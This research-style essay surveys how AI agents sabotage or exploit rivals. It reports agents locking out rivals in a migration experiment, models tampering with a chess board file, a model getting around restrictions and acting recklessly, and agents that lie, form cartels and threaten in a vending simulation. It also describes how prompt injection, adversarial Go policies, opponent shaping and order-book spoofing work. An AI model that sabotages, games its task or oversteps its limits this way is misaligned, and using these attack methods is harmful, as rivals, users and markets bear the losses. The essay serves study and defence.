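An agent might lock out a rival because it expects an attack, or because it would do better without the rival even if no attack were coming. A simple calculation separates the two motives. Suppose an agent believes with probability p that another agent is about to lock it out. If it waits and the belief is right, it loses L. If it strikes first and the belief is wrong, it has disabled a harmless colleague. Call the cost of that mistake C, which covers any penalty and whatever weight the agent gives to the colleague's loss. On average, waiting costs pL and striking costs (1 − p)C, so striking first looks better when

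p > C/(C + L).

If L is 90 and C is 10, a suspicion of just over 10% is enough. If the two costs are equal, the agent must think an attack more likely than not. The first strike also gives the other agent good evidence of hostility, which raises its p and makes it more likely to strike back. Two agents with no ill will can end up fighting this way if each gives too little weight to the chance of being wrong.

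Suppose the agent also gains G if the rival is disabled. Striking is then worthwhile when G + pL > (1 − p)C. If no attack is coming, p is zero and the condition becomes G > C. A strike is sabotage for gain if it meets this second condition, and pre-emptive defence if it is worthwhile only because of the pL term.

An agent can defend itself without sabotaging its rival by restoring its own files or removing a program that is attacking it, since the rival can still do its task as well as before. Locking a rival's whole account stops the rival's ordinary work along with any attack, so it is sabotage even if the agent acts from fear.

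Both motives were probably present in the migration experiment. G was high because the other agents' versions kept displacing the agent's own. But the agents' reasoning and how the truces unfolded also suggest fear or mistaken suspicion. Agents assumed hostility before they knew who the others were, and many stopped fighting once they understood that the others had conflicting orders. Their goals were still just as incompatible, so competition over the backend cannot fully explain the fighting.

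Telling the agents about one another at the start would be a better test. Accurate information should reduce the attacks if most of them come from mistaken suspicion, but it could make them worse if agents attack for gain, because each would know whom to disable. Anthropic's agents always began without this information, so the experiment cannot show how much each motive contributed.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, offers a third explanation, overeagerness. An agent trained hard to complete its tasks may remove anything in its way, with little regard for whether it is an enemy, a rival or somebody's unrelated work. Anderson expects that as such training becomes more aggressive, subtle mistakes will cause surprising conflicts even in settings meant to be cooperative. The shared-directory incident fits this account well.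 It also resembles the behavior Xie and colleagues found in agents that shut down existing services to free a graphics card.

A competitor could also exploit an agent's assumption that others are hostile. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, one of several practitioners quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, points out that an attacker could do this without taking control of the agent. It could alter the shared environment so that the agent thinks it is under attack, and the agent would then do the damage itself. In a field of three, one competitor might provoke the other two into disabling each other. Sabotage normally sets the saboteur back and helps bystanders, but the competitor that provoked the fight would get the bystander's benefit. Nobody in the article reports a case of this, and most of those quoted work for companies that sell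 security products or services.

### Tampering with a game of chess

*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess experiment at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The researchers told language models to win against a chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. The engine was far too strong for the models to beat by ordinary play. It posed no threat to them beyond winning, so fear of attack cannot explain what happened.

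Some models gave themselves a winning game by changing the file that recorded the board position. Models trained to reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, sometimes tampered without any hint that they should. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The instruction to win was evidently ambiguous. A person who asks for a win at chess usually means a win under the rules, but the prompt did not forbid other methods.

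Whether this was sabotage depends on what the tampering did to the engine. Rewriting the position put the engine in a hopeless game but did not impair its ability to calculate. That is closer to cheating, like the evolved program's deletion of the files of correct answers. Stopping the engine, or replacing it with a weaker one, would be sabotage in the full sense. The experiment is still relevant to attacks on rivals, because the access needed to edit a game can also be enough to disable the other player.

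The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still take such shortcuts, at rates that depend heavily on the situation. The five models that Gu and colleagues tested often attempted sabotage, though in games designed to elicit it. In its review of Mythos 5's training, Anthropic found the model recovering reference answers accidentally left in its environment. It also found that Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, at a somewhat higher rate than Opus 4.8. Measurements of the model's internal activity indicate that in some of these cases it registers the action as a transgression while carrying it out. In the internal use that Anthropic monitored, fewer than 0.01% of completions contained attempts to get around restrictions for a user's goal.

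### Copies of one model, and no market

All three agents in each migration episode were copies of the same model, but rivals in a real market often would not be. In other experiments, Anthropic found that copies of one model behave very similarly. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment.

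This similarity could have made the fights worse, since three agents that draw the same hostile conclusion at once will all attack. It could also have made truces easier to reach, because an argument that persuades one copy is likely to persuade the others. Agents from different companies might escalate less evenly and trust one another's proposals less, and their truce rate could be much lower than 98%. Paliskara and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba and found that problems such as overriding other users' requests varied considerably with the model and the environment.

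The agents in the migration experiment also had no customers or profits, and no prize for finishing ahead of the others. A prize would increase G and make attacks more attractive, which suggests that the experiment could understate the problem for competitors with the same access. Anderson describes how agents behaved in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which they run rival vending-machine businesses. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in the simulation. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either. Anderson does not report that any of these agents disabled a rival's software.

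Competing firms seldom give one another's agents administrator rights, which limits the danger. Giving each agent its own account and resources would remove most of the opportunities for sabotage seen in these cases. The risk is greater where one organiser runs all the competitors on its own machines, as a programming contest might, or where one company sets several agents to work on the same problem and keeps only the best result.

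## Moves and messages that make a rival's model fail

AI agents running on separate machines must still see each other's moves to play a game and read each other's messages to negotiate. An agent can attack a rival through these moves or messages, causing the rival's model to make mistakes a beginner would avoid while its software keeps running normally.

### Training a player to beat one opponent

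An adversarial policy is a way of playing that an attacker has trained to make a particular opponent's model fail, rather than to play well in general. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) sets out a method for training one. The attacker obtains a copy of the victim's policy and freezes it so that it stops learning, then uses reinforcement learning to train its own policy over many games against the copy. Because the frozen victim always follows the same rule, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. This turns the two-player game into a one-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can tackle.

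Let sₜ be the state of the game at step t, aₜ the attacker's action and bₜ the victim's. The attacker looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

R is the attacker's reward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards a little less weight. Each new state depends on both players' actions, but the frozen policy supplies every bₜ. Gleave and colleagues gave the attacker a reward only at the end of a match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. The attacker needs to observe how the victim acts, but doesn't need access to the inside of its network.

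This sum includes no other opponent, so the resulting attacker can beat a very strong player and lose to a weak one. Suppose a program plays superbly in every position that normally comes up but badly misjudges one rare kind. An attacker that can steer the game into such a position will win, even if it plays poorly on the way there. A beginner without that blind spot will take advantage of its poor moves. The attacker then beats the program, the program beats the beginner and the beginner beats the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors.

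Developers often train game-playing programs by self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. Idealised versions of self-play arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training falls short of this, probably because the copies share weaknesses and seldom reach the positions that would expose them. A successful attack shows that a program's worst-case performance is at least as bad as its performance against that attack. A failed attack shows much less, since a better search might still find a weakness.

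### Robots that won lying down

The victims in the 2019 experiments were simulated robots that another research group had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of matches against the runner, and the adversarial blocker won 86% without standing up. It dropped to the floor and lay in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

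To find out why the adversarial blocker won, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing its view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The ordinary blocker's win rate then rose to 78%, but the blinded runner won 99% of matches against the adversarial blocker. The adversarial blocker had evidently been winning because of what the runner saw. Unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of matches.

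The rules and the robots' bodies both limited the attack. In a sumo game, where a player that falls loses at once, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack was much less effective in a version with four-legged robots, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe instead of 24. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that a victim is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of what it observes. They point out that a trader's orders also reach rival programs indirectly, through the exchange's data feed.

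Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained on that opponent alone lost its ability to handle the ordinary blocker, while one retrained on a mixture of the two lost much less of it. New attackers trained against both retrained runners won at least as often as the first had, but they did so by lying down where the runner would trip over them, which is closer to real blocking. Retraining therefore seems to have made the runner somewhat harder to confuse.

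### Beating KataGo

These robots were clumsy, so a more skilful victim might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, measured in "visits" per move. At 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

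The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. When searching for a move, their program used the network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained program would lose every game against a strong version of KataGo and learn little, so they trained it against older, weaker versions first and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After KataGo was given one hand-written rule about when it may pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 games they played.

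The researchers then attacked the patched version and found a deeper weakness. The new attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a typical game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, where each move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. The attacker lost to human amateurs, and training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

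Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the ring attack by studying the attacking program's games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The attacking program, trained only on KataGo, did much worse against two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People have since used ring attacks against several more programs. A company can therefore keep its model private and still be vulnerable to a rival, who can find a weakness in an open program and try it on closed ones.

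### Three defences and how they failed

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker was soon winning almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence after it had had more time to work, and tried two others. The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which might judge large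 shapes differently. The team had to train its own transformer program, which reached roughly the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions, December 2023 network | Luring the defender into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same defence, May 2024 network | A larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
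| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same defence | New attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

All but the first of these attacks used rings. The differences between the rings hardly matter to a human player, so someone who has learned to defend against one can defend against the others. The networks learned each variant separately and did not generalize from what the variants had in common. The transformer result shows that the type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing only an opponent that chooses moves the same way may discourage exploration.

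The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where its progress stopped. Defending against any one known attack also took relatively little computing power. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much as training the defender against them. But a deployed program also faces new attacks, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into its victim.

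Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender might eventually become safe by training on a large enough variety of attacks, or by using methods that train a population of differing strategies. They also suggest letting a defender update itself while an attacker is still probing it. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not show how a 2026 KataGo network would fare. The 2025 thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still cites the KataGo attack as evidence that multi-agent systems are vulnerable. It also presents MADRID, which searches for situations in which a given agent fails, without training an attacker for each one.

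*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) found a similar back-and-forth in robotics. Coding agents developed attacks and defences for a simulated car and a simulated walking robot over eight generations. New attacks defeated earlier defences, and countermeasures then partly offset those attacks. In generations five and six, attackers targeted the new defence itself. Each robot had only one eight-generation run, so the experiment is weak evidence of which side would win in the long term.

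### When a trap becomes sabotage

The test for sabotage is whether an action would still help an agent if its rival did no worse, and the blindfolded runner experiment comes close to applying it directly. When the runner could not see its opponent, the blocker won about 1% of matches by lying on the floor, so the posture had almost no value as blocking. It had worked by disrupting the runner's control of its own body, which points to sabotage even though the blocker broke no rule of the game.

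The ring attack on KataGo is harder to classify. It also gains nothing against a player who sees it coming, but the same is true of any trap in Go. As with a bluff in poker, the relevant question is whether the rival can still play. KataGo was already unable to judge rings before the game began, and the attack did not impair its judgment of anything else. Judging which groups of stones will survive is also a large part of what Go tests. The attack therefore looks like legitimate exploitation of a weakness, much like a chess player preparing for an opponent's favourite opening.

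In a tournament meant to find the best player, a program that loses to amateurs could knock out a superhuman one. An organiser can address this by making every entrant play many different opponents, which would leave the ring attacker near the bottom of the table. For a company that relies on a model to trade or drive, the loss itself matters more than which program is the better player, because competitors or criminals could exploit the same blind spot, or chance events could trigger it.

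### Steering how a rival learns

Opponent shaping exploits a victim that is still learning, whereas an adversarial policy exploits one that stays the same. A shaping agent chooses its moves partly to influence what the other agent learns, giving up some reward now to gain more later from the other agent's changed behavior.

An early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, calculated how the agent's own moves would change the opponent's next update. It required knowing the opponent's learning rule and accounted for only one update ahead. Later methods instead let the agent play through many of the opponent's updates and learn from the total result. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models.

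The experiment used two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, which played simple two-choice games by producing one word or letter per move. Each trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated itself after each episode to score higher in the next, and treated the other player as unchanging. The other copy, the shaper, updated itself only after all five episodes, to increase its total over the trial. Its reward therefore included the later effects of what its early moves had taught the opponent. It also saw a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred, which let it track changes in the opponent's play.

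In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up always defecting, or acting against each other's interests, and each earned 1 point per round. When one of them was a shaper, it earned 3.96 points per round and its opponent earned 0.10. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally let it decline further. The opponent learned to keep cooperating with a partner that almost never cooperated, although it could have earned more by defecting.

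| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies (zero-sum) | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

An ordinary learner that received a summary of the current episode's moves did not achieve this, so extra information alone does not explain the result. Shapers trained against opponents with different initial behaviors also succeeded.

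In the prisoner's dilemma, this meets the definition of sabotage because the shaper gained by making its opponent worse at collecting points. If the opponent had kept defecting, as it learned to do against an ordinary partner, the shaper could have earned at most 1 point per round. The same technique can also help both players. In a stag hunt, two players do best by hunting large game together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points, and nine in ten pairs ended up hunting hares. With a shaper, both players earned about 3.96. When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, its opponent's earnings rose from 1 to 2.86.

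A company can block this kind of shaping by freezing its agent after training. But freezing also helps an attacker train an adversarial policy, because the copy the attacker practises against will still match the deployed agent. Regular retraining that excludes data from direct competitors might reduce both risks, though none of these experiments tested it.

Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model and games with only two choices, so their results do not show how a frontier model would behave in a market. Their agents also could not talk to each other. Language might make shaping easier, because an agent could make promises or threats, or harder, because the victim could ask questions.

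### Prompt injection in a negotiation contest

An attacker can target a rival's model more directly by sending it messages that contain prompt injections. These work because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and the attacker's messages as text.

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a contest that shows how much an agent can gain by making a rival's model fail. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent negotiated twice with every other, over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. The organisers measured how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, how satisfied the other agent was afterwards, and how quickly they finished.

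The agent that claimed the most value, Inject+Voss, used an injection to make the other agent disclose the offers it was prepared to make. Whenever the other agent proposed something worse than it had disclosed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that, a method borrowed from the negotiation expert Chris Voss.

Taivo Pungas, the entry's author, works for Pactum, a company that sells AI negotiation to large firms. In *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, Pungas gives two reasons why the attack worked. Once a model had stated its limits, it tended to stick to them, as if to stay consistent. The contest software also presented every negotiation message to the models as a user message, labeled with the speaker. Pungas discovered this hidden format only through trial and error. It may have made the models especially easy to fool, so a system that separates the parties'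 messages more clearly might resist better.

Injection did not win the contest overall. The overall ranking counted the other agents' satisfaction as well as value claimed, and Inject+Voss was in the bottom 4% of entries for satisfaction. The overall winner, NegoMate, used instructions for its model to prepare at length before each negotiation by working out its goals, its limits and what the other side might want, with safeguards to keep this reasoning secret. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction.

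Ordinary ruthless bargaining worked less well than injection. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent that was told only winning mattered. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled even to claim value. Friendly agents generally did better because they reached more deals, although they got slightly less from each one.

This result probably depends heavily on the scoring. Inject+Voss would have been close to the best entry in the contest for an agent that sells once to a stranger and doesn't need to care about the buyer's opinion. Language models also produced the satisfaction scores, although Vaccaro and colleagues found a moderate correlation of about 0.58 with human judgements.

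### Tricking, lying and bluffing

A human negotiator may also ask the other side for its lowest price, but Walsh explains in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that people would probably recognise the request as improper, whereas a model built to follow instructions may comply. An injection helps the attacker only by making the other model serve the attacker instead of its owner, so it counts as sabotage under the definition. A false claim about a rival offer is closer to a bluff, because the other side can still doubt it.

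Some contests make deception part of the task. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* rewards programs both for the agreements they reach and for how well they mislead their opponents. Entrants know this in advance and can prepare, so misleading a rival about one's preferences is as legitimate there as bluffing in poker. Traders in a market could claim the same defence only if its organisers had announced a similar rule.

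Manipulation can also affect agents other than its target. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues built negotiation games in which several parties with different priorities had to agree on one deal (*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, 2023). When they steered one agent towards greed or manipulation, the compromising agents changed their behaviour too, sometimes conceding more to the greedy agent. An agent with sound judgement may therefore still lose out because another party gives way.

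Pressure can also work without hidden instructions. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against a seller that begged and pretended to be desperate. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, scored 0.38 on a measure of the buyer's economic result. A much smaller open model that had learned bargaining through reinforcement learning scored 0.70. The smaller model closed a deal in 77% of negotiations, fewer than the leading models, but got much better prices. Training also reduced how often it exceeded its budget, from 7.8% of cases to 0.2%. The larger models seem to have accepted worse prices to close deals, a tendency that a competitor could exploit without any technical skill.

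### Defences against injected instructions

*Organizational Control Layer* (2026) tested a defence in price negotiations. A separate software layer checked a selling agent's proposals before they took effect and enforced fixed price limits. The buyers followed 50 adversarial profiles based on real bargaining, and some tried to take over the seller's role or extract private information. The layer intercepted 94% of problem cases when the seller ran on GPT-5.4, 82% with Gemini 3.1 and 60% with Qwen 3.5. These rates combine injection with cruder tactics such as absurdly low offers, so the rate for injection alone could be quite different. The price limits also had a drawback, as the agent did slightly better without the layer when the buyer's maximum was close to the seller's minimum.

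In more general tests of agents, defences made prompt injection succeed less often but did not stop it. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), 73.2% of attacks succeeded against undefended models. Filtering suspicious content reduced this to 41.0%, clearer boundaries between instructions and data reduced it to 23.4%, and the full set of defences reduced it to 8.7%. Most of the remaining successes were sophisticated attacks, the kind a well-funded competitor would use.

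As in Go, a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that rewrites injected text until it gets past the defence in place. Training a detector on these rewrites would not solve the problem, because the attacker can run the same process against the new detector. The defences that held up best restricted which sources an agent could use for the details of an action, such as the amount or recipient of a payment, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

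*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, another defence that works outside the model's own judgement. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, and attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time, though the second figure may be low only because the adapted attack was weak. The defence also reduced the agent's success at its own tasks from 47.5% to 20.8% in a messaging application, and defended runs needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. In a race between agents, a defence that slows its user this much would itself help the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), which used Gemini 4 Argon as its strongest attacker, concluded that prompt injection remains unsolved.

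A negotiating agent is particularly hard to protect because it must read what the other side writes. Restricting the source of a payment amount can stop an injected message from changing the price directly, but the agent could still reveal its lowest acceptable price in conversation. Pungas recommends using the language model for the conversation and ordinary software for the arithmetic and limits. A stricter design could keep the lowest price in the software and show the model only whether each offer is acceptable. The model could not then disclose the figure outright, although a patient opponent might still find it through repeated offers.

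### Detecting a source that lies

Even an agent that ignores every injected instruction can act on false information. Anthropic measured how well its models detect false reports. In each test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see, relying on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about matters that affected the decisions, and nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

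Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One averaged all the scouts' reports, including the liar's. The other ignored a scout as soon as two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second rule. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

A competitor would be harder to catch than this scout because it could tell the truth until a decision mattered, and it would choose lies that nobody else could check. Comparing overlapping reports worked in the test, but a negotiation between two agents may have no third source to compare. The results are therefore better evidence about markets with several sources of information than about private negotiations.

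Agents that distrusted any claim made by only one agent would do better against the lying scout but worse in a second experiment. In it, Anthropic divided facts among groups of four agents so that the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong choice, and the facts that only one agent held pointed to the right one. To succeed, an agent had to insist on the evidence only it had, and the others had to believe it. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%. Anthropic observes that people handle the trade-off between trust and suspicion partly through reputations and courts, which penalize lying, and that agents do not yet have anything equivalent.

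## False orders that mislead rival trading algorithms

An exchange's order book is a public list of how many units traders want to buy and sell at each price. Trading programs use it to predict where the price will go next, so a competitor can mislead many of them at once by placing orders it intends to cancel.

### Why programs read the order book

A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a set quantity at a given price or better. If nobody will trade at that price, the order stays in the order book until someone does or the trader cancels it. The highest offer to buy in the book is the best bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the best ask. Among orders at the same price, the earliest usually trades first.

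Many buyers waiting opposite few sellers suggest that the price is about to rise. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measure this imbalance as

(units at the best bid − units at the best ask) / (units at the best bid + units at the best ask).

The order book's imbalance runs from −1 to 1, and a book counts as "buy-heavy" above 1/3 and "sell-heavy" below −1/3. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, orders to buy Apple shares immediately arrived 0.525 times a second when the book was buy-heavy and 0.060 times a second when it was sell-heavy. The orders were smaller when the book was buy-heavy, but they still added up to about 33 shares a second, compared with 9 when it was sell-heavy.

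How well the order book predicts prices depends on the stock. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose et al., 2026) estimated this from one day of Nasdaq data in June 2012. A shift from a balanced book to a completely one-sided one predicted a price move over the next second of 0.48 of half the bid-ask spread for Microsoft and 0.35 for Intel, but only about 0.02 for Apple, which then had a much higher share price and a wider spread. A spoofer could presumably have gained little by faking an imbalance in Apple's book.

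Even a strong correlation between orders and prices does not prove that false orders move prices. Genuine buyers may place bids because they know something about the stock. A false bid reflects no such knowledge, so it can move the price only as long as other traders cannot tell it from a genuine one.

### A false bid, step by step

Suppose traders are bidding for 10 units at 100 and offering 10 units at 101. One common estimate of the unit's value is a size-weighted price, which weights each price by the quantity waiting on the opposite side:

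(100 × 10 + 101 × 10) / 20 = 100.50.

The weights cross over because a long queue of buyers makes it more likely that the next trade will happen at the sellers' price. Now suppose that the 10 units on offer belong to a spoofer, who adds false bids for another 90 units at 100. The estimate becomes

(100 × 10 + 101 × 100) / 110 ≈ 100.91.

A rival's program buys immediately if the price is no more than 0.25 above its estimate. At first it did not buy at 101, which was 0.50 above the estimate. After the false bids, 101 is only 0.09 above, so the program buys all 10 units from the spoofer, who then cancels the false bids for 90 units. If other sellers now offer 10 units at 101, the estimate returns to 100.50. The program has paid 5 more for its 10 units than it now estimates they are worth, although its software and formula worked as designed.

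The spoofer also risks having its false orders filled. The genuine bids at 100 arrived first, so a sale of 10 units fills only those, but a sale of 100 units leaves the spoofer owning 90 units it never wanted. Spoofers therefore need to cancel quickly, and a program can do that far faster than a person.

Layering spreads the deception over many orders. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) describe it as placing a relatively large number of orders on one side of the book to cause an unwarranted change in price. Because public order books do not name traders, several bids from one account can look like demand from many people.

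*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), following earlier research on detection, uses "quote stuffing" to mean a rapid series of orders between the best bid and the best ask that creates the illusion of a bidding war. The term more commonly means a flood of orders and cancellations that slows down other traders' systems. Such a flood overloads a rival's software rather than misleading it, much like the distant moves that exhausted opponents' memory in the 1997 tournament.

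### Michael Coscia's decoys

The United States made spoofing a crime in 2010. The following year Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned two programs that used small orders to trade and large ones to move the price. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the appeal court's opinion, describes one round in copper futures. The program offered to sell five contracts slightly above the market price, then placed large buy orders at rising prices just below that offer. Once the five contracts had sold, it bid for five contracts at a lower price and placed sell orders totalling 184 contracts. It then bought its five contracts and cancelled the sell orders. The whole round took about two-thirds of a second.

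Over about ten weeks, Coscia placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million, or roughly $3 per large order. The programs' designer testified that Coscia had asked for something that acted "like a decoy", which the designer understood as a way to get a reaction from other algorithms. Several of the victims were sophisticated trading firms. A witness from Citadel described losing $480 in 400 milliseconds, one from Teza Technologies described losing $10,000 in an hour, and one from XTX Markets described probable losses in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

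Coscia argued that the large orders were real orders that anyone could have accepted, which was true while they were in the book. But the program cancelled the large orders as soon as anyone filled part of one, and it had no such rule for the small orders. On a second exchange where Coscia used the same programs, about 52% of the small orders traded, compared with 0.5% of the large ones. A jury convicted Coscia on all counts, the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeal court upheld the conviction and the sentence in 2017.

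### Navinder Sarao and the flash crash

Navinder Sarao placed large orders for S&P 500 futures on one side of the market to give a false impression of interest, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016). The US Department of Justice says he admitted using an automated trading program, among other methods, between at least January 2009 and April 2014. He pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, becoming the second person convicted of criminally spoofing US futures markets, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). In a separate civil case, a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

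Sarao had faced a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. He received one year of home detention in 2020, after four months in a London jail, because he had given prosecutors what they called "extraordinary cooperation". He showed investigators how to recognise spoofing in an order book, and they used what they learned to reprogram their detection software. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that prosecutors had since charged more than a dozen people.

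Sarao's part in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour, is still disputed. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, alleged that his orders at times made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the order book that day. The 2010 report on the crash by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission instead emphasised an investment company's automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts. The two explanations are compatible, since false sell orders could have weakened a market that a large genuine sale then overwhelmed. However, Sarao's share of the waiting sell orders does not show how much of the fall in price he caused. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) is suitably cautious in saying that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

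Convictions like these establish that spoofing occurs and can take money from other algorithms, but not how common it is. Cancelling an order is normal. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, half of them in under a second. Prosecutors therefore need evidence beyond the cancellations themselves, and in Coscia's case they had the programmer's testimony and two order sizes with very different cancellation rates. If an algorithm had taught itself to spoof, there would be no instructions to spoof for prosecutors to find. The number of cases also depends on how hard the authorities look. Byrd notes that the CFTC brought and settled 16 spoofing cases in 2020, one of them for a record $920 million.

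### When traders do better to ignore the book

Researchers can measure the harm directly in simulations by running the same market with and without a spoofer. Wang and colleagues simulated a market with 28 or 65 ordinary traders, each with its own imperfect estimate of what a security was worth. Some traders used only that estimate. Others, called learners here, also used the order book to judge how likely an order at each price was to succeed, and chose the price with the highest expected gain.

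The spoofer kept a false bid for 200 units just below the best genuine bid, in an order book that otherwise held an average of 12 or 30 units per side. This misled the learning algorithms. Buyers estimated that low bids would fail, sellers estimated that higher asks would succeed, and the price rose.

In the 28-trader markets, the learners as a group lost an average of 184 points of surplus, the model's measure of gains from trade, while the traders who ignored the book gained 19. With 65 traders, the learners lost 238 and the others gained 40. The learners' losses are around 1% of all the gains available in the smaller market and about half that in the larger one. When the spoofer also bought and resold a single unit, the false bids added only about 4 points to its profit. Spoofing can therefore hurt other traders much more than it benefits the spoofer, although a spoofer who traded more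 units would presumably earn more.

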